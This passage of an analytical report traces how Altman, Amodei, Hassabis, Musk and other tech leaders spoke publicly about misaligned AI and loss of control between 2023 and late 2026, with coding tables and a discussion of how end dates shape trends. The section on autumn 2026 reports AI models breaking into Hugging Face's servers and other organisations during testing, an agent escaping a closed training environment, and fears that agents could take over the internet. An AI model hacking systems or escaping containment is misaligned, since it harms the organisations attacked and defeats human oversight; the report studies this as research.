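The post Altman wrote in April 2026, after the attack on his house, is harder to classify. The suspect had written about fears that AI would "lead to human extinction", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026). Altman asked for calmer rhetoric, but he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". His reason was the size of the change to society, which a coder should not read as loss of control. In an Axios interview summarised that month in *OpenAI's warning* (2026), he stressed the near-term dangers of cyberattacks and biological threats, which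 are forms of misuse.

A week after the attack, Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that the policy chief, Chris Lehane, was also asking industry leaders to tone down their language. If calmer language had become a lasting policy, Altman's clear warnings should have stayed rare for the rest of the year.

They did stay rare for a few months. OpenAI's *Our principles*, which TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* describes as deliberately credited to Altman, predicted periods when developers would have to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, which TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* attributes to Altman and Pachocki, added that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". Both texts treat control as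 a requirement, but neither describes what happens if it fails.

Altman was more direct by late August. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...* (2026) reports that his main worry in an interview with the podcaster David Senra was that a few companies or people would control AI. But TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that he also worried about AI acting on its own and possibly escaping human control. In September he told the United Nations Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

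| Date | Altman's statement | Counts under |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Losing control of AGI is not his top worry, but people need to work on it | Both |
| May 2024 | "mitigate the serious risks" | Neither |
| September 2024 | AI will change most jobs | Neither |
| December 2024 | "I think we know how to deal with that" | Neither |
| June 2025 | Social media feeds are misaligned AI | Both, at the lowest severity |
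| July 2025 | People might lose control of a superintelligent system | Both |
| April 2026 | "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified" | Neither |
| June 2026 | Powerful systems must be "subject to human control" | Broad only |
| August 2026 | AI might escape human control | Both, if the paraphrase is accurate |
| September 2026 | "We could lose control of the future to AI" | Both |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence "may also be beyond our control" | Both |

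The May 2024 statement comes from a reply that Altman and Brockman wrote after Leike resigned. In the closing paragraph, quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they name no particular danger and say only that there is "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI.

On this record, Altman's talk about misaligned AI fell during 2024, stayed mild until the middle of 2025 and was strong again by September 2026. But uses of "alignment" on OpenAI's website rose slightly from 2023 to 2024. Some of his attention moved to a different worry, concentrated power, which he brought up in the Fox News interview, *The Gentle Singularity* and the post about the attack, and which dominated the interview with Senra. None of the five coding categories covers that worry, so a coder would have to file it under "other". A study of Altman should probably give it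 its own category.

Altman and Brockman expressed more alarm about superintelligence in a November 2026 post than in the OpenAI post on governing it that they published with Sutskever in May 2023. In 2023 they expected such systems to "have power beyond any technology yet created", but still argued for building them despite the risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In 2026, Constantin reports, they wrote that they would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant surrendering "humanity's control over its own future". The two posts can be compared closely because they share a company, a subject and two authors.

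### Amodei

In November 2024 Amodei said that slowing down was "the last thing we wanna do". Less than two years later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. His position on the remedy seems to have reversed, but he could have believed in the danger at both times.

His own explanation is that AI changed. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". In his January 2026 essay, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he had already written that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Both passages support the idea that executives warn more as powerful AI gets nearer, though a speaker's account of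 his own reasons is weak evidence of his actual reasons.

Amodei's four best-known essays differ greatly in how much they deal with misalignment. The most recent, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is about legislation. It proposes five principles, including speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

| Essay | Main subject | Where misalignment comes in |
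|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | How much AI could improve life | In none of the five areas it covers |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | The dangers of powerful AI | In the first of five groups of risks |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Why and how to slow down | In both of the reasons for slowing down |
| *Part 2*, November 2026 | Principles for legislation | In passages on losing control, next to others on misuse |

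The share of an essay that is about misalignment can mislead, though. The January essay is 19,000 words long according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, and 20,000 according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. If its five groups of risks took up equal space, the one about misalignment would be nearly 4,000 words, about as long as the whole November essay, according to Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The September essay gives its two reasons for slowing down in about 290 words. It had far less text about the danger than the January essay but a far greater effect on the news.

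The January essay also needs careful coding, because Amodei affirms the danger but rejects one well-known argument for it. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects to how he treats the idea that a powerful AI system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Amodei calls the idea a "hidden assumption", and the commenter replies that it is "a carefully argued conclusion". A coder who saw only that passage might mark Amodei as dismissing misalignment, though he describes it at greater length in this essay than in any other.

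Amodei kept talking about misaligned AI after publishing *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic 14,000-word essay, in late 2024. In November 2024, the same month he declined to give a probability of catastrophe, he told Fridman that he worried about both catastrophic misuse and models acting on their own in ways that people find hard to control. In April 2025, he argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to be able to see inside AI models, partly because training might produce systems that deceive people or seek power.

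Amodei emphasized misalignment less for some months while he wrote about AI's benefits, and more of his warnings in 2025 were about jobs, but he never stopped talking about misalignment. By January 2026 he was saying more about it than he had in 2023. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published that June, is an exception because it opens with the slowness of political institutions. He writes often enough that critics can support very different descriptions of him by choosing different essays.

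### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis has written less himself, and many of his remarks do not name a mechanism. In October 2023 he compared AI's risks with climate change, warning of an unspecified catastrophe. He was more specific in a remark about deception by AI systems, which the Future of Life Institute had recorded by November 2025. The institute's assessment of Google DeepMind's leaders did not change between July 2025 and July 2026.

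Hassabis spoke more often about urgency in 2026. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported in July that he wanted action during the "precious window before AGI arrives". In September he attended a summit at which King Charles warned AI leaders about existential dangers. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reported that Hassabis said there that AGI was a few years away. In 2015 he had said that any technology worth worrying about was many decades off. The shorter forecast is not itself a warning, but it could explain why he would talk about the danger more.

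A headline made Hassabis's mild statement of 30 November 2026 sound stronger. That day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Hassabis shared Burnham's statement and, according to *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential for managing AI's risks and realising its potential. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) included him among the leaders pleading for strict limits. But as reported, he implied a danger of losing control without stating one, and he asked for balance, so his comment counts only under the broad definition.

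On this evidence Hassabis's talk held roughly steady. The gaps are large enough to hide a dip.

Musk's record for these years is even thinner. His "go Terminator" remark in July 2023 was about machines turning on people. In October 2024 he estimated that AI might go bad, but he did not specify the cause. In 2025 he predicted that AI would be in charge, which is about people losing control, but a coder would have to decide whether he meant it as a warning. In September 2026 he supported the direction of Amodei's essay.

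There is no sign that Musk went quiet about misaligned AI. He may have become vaguer about it between 2023 and 2024, but one remark from each year isn't enough to show that.

### Leaders who had little to say in the first place

Some technology executives never warned much about misaligned AI, so their silence in 2025 doesn't show that they retreated. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. He answered "more hysterical", and compared those who worried to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. In April 2024 he said that nothing his company or others would be working on in the next year was "really in the ballpark" of existential risks. Lovely quotes both answers, and the later one is, if anything, slightly more cautious, because he limited it to one year.

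Satya Nadella gave one clear warning, in February 2023, when he said in answer to a question that runaway AI would be "a real problem". He proposed beginning with uses in which people are "unquestionably" in charge. His count of warnings could fall from one to zero just because nobody asked him the question again.

Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. The magazine also quoted him answering an audience question on another occasion by saying that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop", which comes close to admitting that there is something to control. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and in December 2023 he still thought AI was more likely to save people than destroy them.

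Articles about "tech leaders" sometimes group these men with Altman and Amodei. A reader who hears Zuckerberg dismiss the danger in 2024 and remembers Altman warning about it in 2023 may mistake a difference between two people for a change over time.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and in early August Meta reported a similar case. Veiga notes that people had disabled some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Even so, nobody had asked the models to attack those targets.

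On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that this development might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

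Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Because all three were responding to the same essay, their replies are weaker evidence of a change of mood than separate, unprompted statements would be.

Altman and Amodei both addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that they warned of people losing control of AI and of AI getting into the wrong hands. Amodei's most quoted line, reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), was that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Because that line doesn't specify a cause, it counts only under the broad definition, while Altman's most quoted line, about losing control, counts under both. This is the reverse of what the two men's reputations would suggest.

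On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman's memo and Hassabis's comment appeared within hours of one another. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the quality of its alignment", as Landymore reports. He sounded more confident than in September, writing that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small".

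Some of these statements depended on an invitation. Excluding the Security Council meeting and Hassabis's reply to Burnham would remove Altman's plainest spoken sentence that autumn and Hassabis's only statement on 30 November. The two essays and the memo would remain, since the companies' leaders published them on their own initiative. The strict count for autumn 2026 therefore depends less than the broad count on events organised by others, as it did in 2023.

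The break-ins can raise the count without making anyone more candid. Suppose an executive makes two general statements about misalignment each month, plus three about each incident. His count rises from two in a month with no incidents to eight in a month with two, though he is no more willing to talk. One remedy is to count passages about incidents separately. In Amodei's September essay, this would remove the second reason for slowing down from the general count and leave the first.

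Amodei published his long essay on the dangers in January 2026, about six months before the break-ins, so they cannot explain why he was already saying more than in 2023. They fit Altman's record much better, because his texts of April and June 2026 contain no strict misalignment statement and his clear warnings that year began in August. OpenAI had another incident in September, when an agent escaped from a closed training environment and the company paused work on its most capable models. But Altman had already warned about losing control in July 2025, a year before the break-ins, so he did not get the idea from them.

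Two explanations based on self-interest can be tested against the events of autumn 2026. One is Air Street's suggestion that technology companies changed their tone to suit the incoming Trump administration. If that were the only reason, executives should have stayed quiet for as long as the administration disliked such talk. But they gave warnings that autumn, while the administration still disliked it. In September, President Trump called the risks to humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News, and his science adviser argued against new global controls at the Security Council.

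The same article, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, suggests that the companies were also pursuing political goals before the November midterm elections and wanted to look cautious before selling shares to the public. Karpf (2026) similarly notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his own company was winning it. The warnings were still continuing on 30 November, after the elections, but the stock-market listings could still be part of the explanation.

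### Three end dates

The table compares each man's 2023 statements with those from the months before each end date: the second half of 2024, the first half of 2025, and July to early December 2026. "Lower" and "higher" refer to how clearly and seriously he described misaligned AI, because the evidence is not sufficient to compare how often he discussed it.

| Speaker | 2023 | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
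|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A misaligned AGI "could cause grievous harm" | Lower: people know how to deal with tools smarter than they are | Lower: alignment is a problem to solve, with social media as the example | At least as high: "We could lose control of the future to AI" |
| Amodei | 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, partly from the models themselves | Mixed: an essay on benefits, but a warning about models acting on their own | About the same: models might deceive people or seek power | Higher: loss of control is the main reason to slow down |
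| Hassabis | Signed the extinction statement | Unknown | Probably about the same | About the same: supports human control |
| Musk | AI might "go Terminator" | Less specific: AI might go "bad" | Unknown | Unclear: supports Amodei's direction |

Someone who stopped looking at the end of 2024 would find a clear fall for Altman, some support for the trend in Musk's vaguer remark, and an essay by Amodei that seemed to confirm it. Lovely saw roughly this when he wrote that December. By mid-2025 only Altman was clearly below his 2023 level, and in December 2026 none of the four executives was.

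Small shifts in these dates also change the results. If the middle period ended on 31 July 2025 instead of 30 June, it would include Altman's remark to the Federal Reserve conference, and his entry would change from "lower" to "about the same". If the last period ended in June 2026, it would exclude everything Altman said after the break-ins, and he would still look quieter than in 2023, while Amodei would already look louder because of his January essay.

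December 2026 is also an unusual end date. That autumn was probably the most intense period of warnings since 2023, so an analyst who ends there has chosen a peak, as has one who starts in May 2023. The executives will probably say less about misaligned AI in some later season even if their opinions don't change, and somebody will report another decline.

Three findings hold at every end date. The four executives were never all silent at once about the danger of AI acting on its own, because Amodei was describing it in November 2024, in April 2025 and throughout the autumn of 2026. Altman's public position changed the most, so a claim about "AI executives" based mainly on quotations from him will change with the end date. Zuckerberg and Nadella can't have contributed to a decline, since neither had made more than an occasional remark about the danger to begin with.
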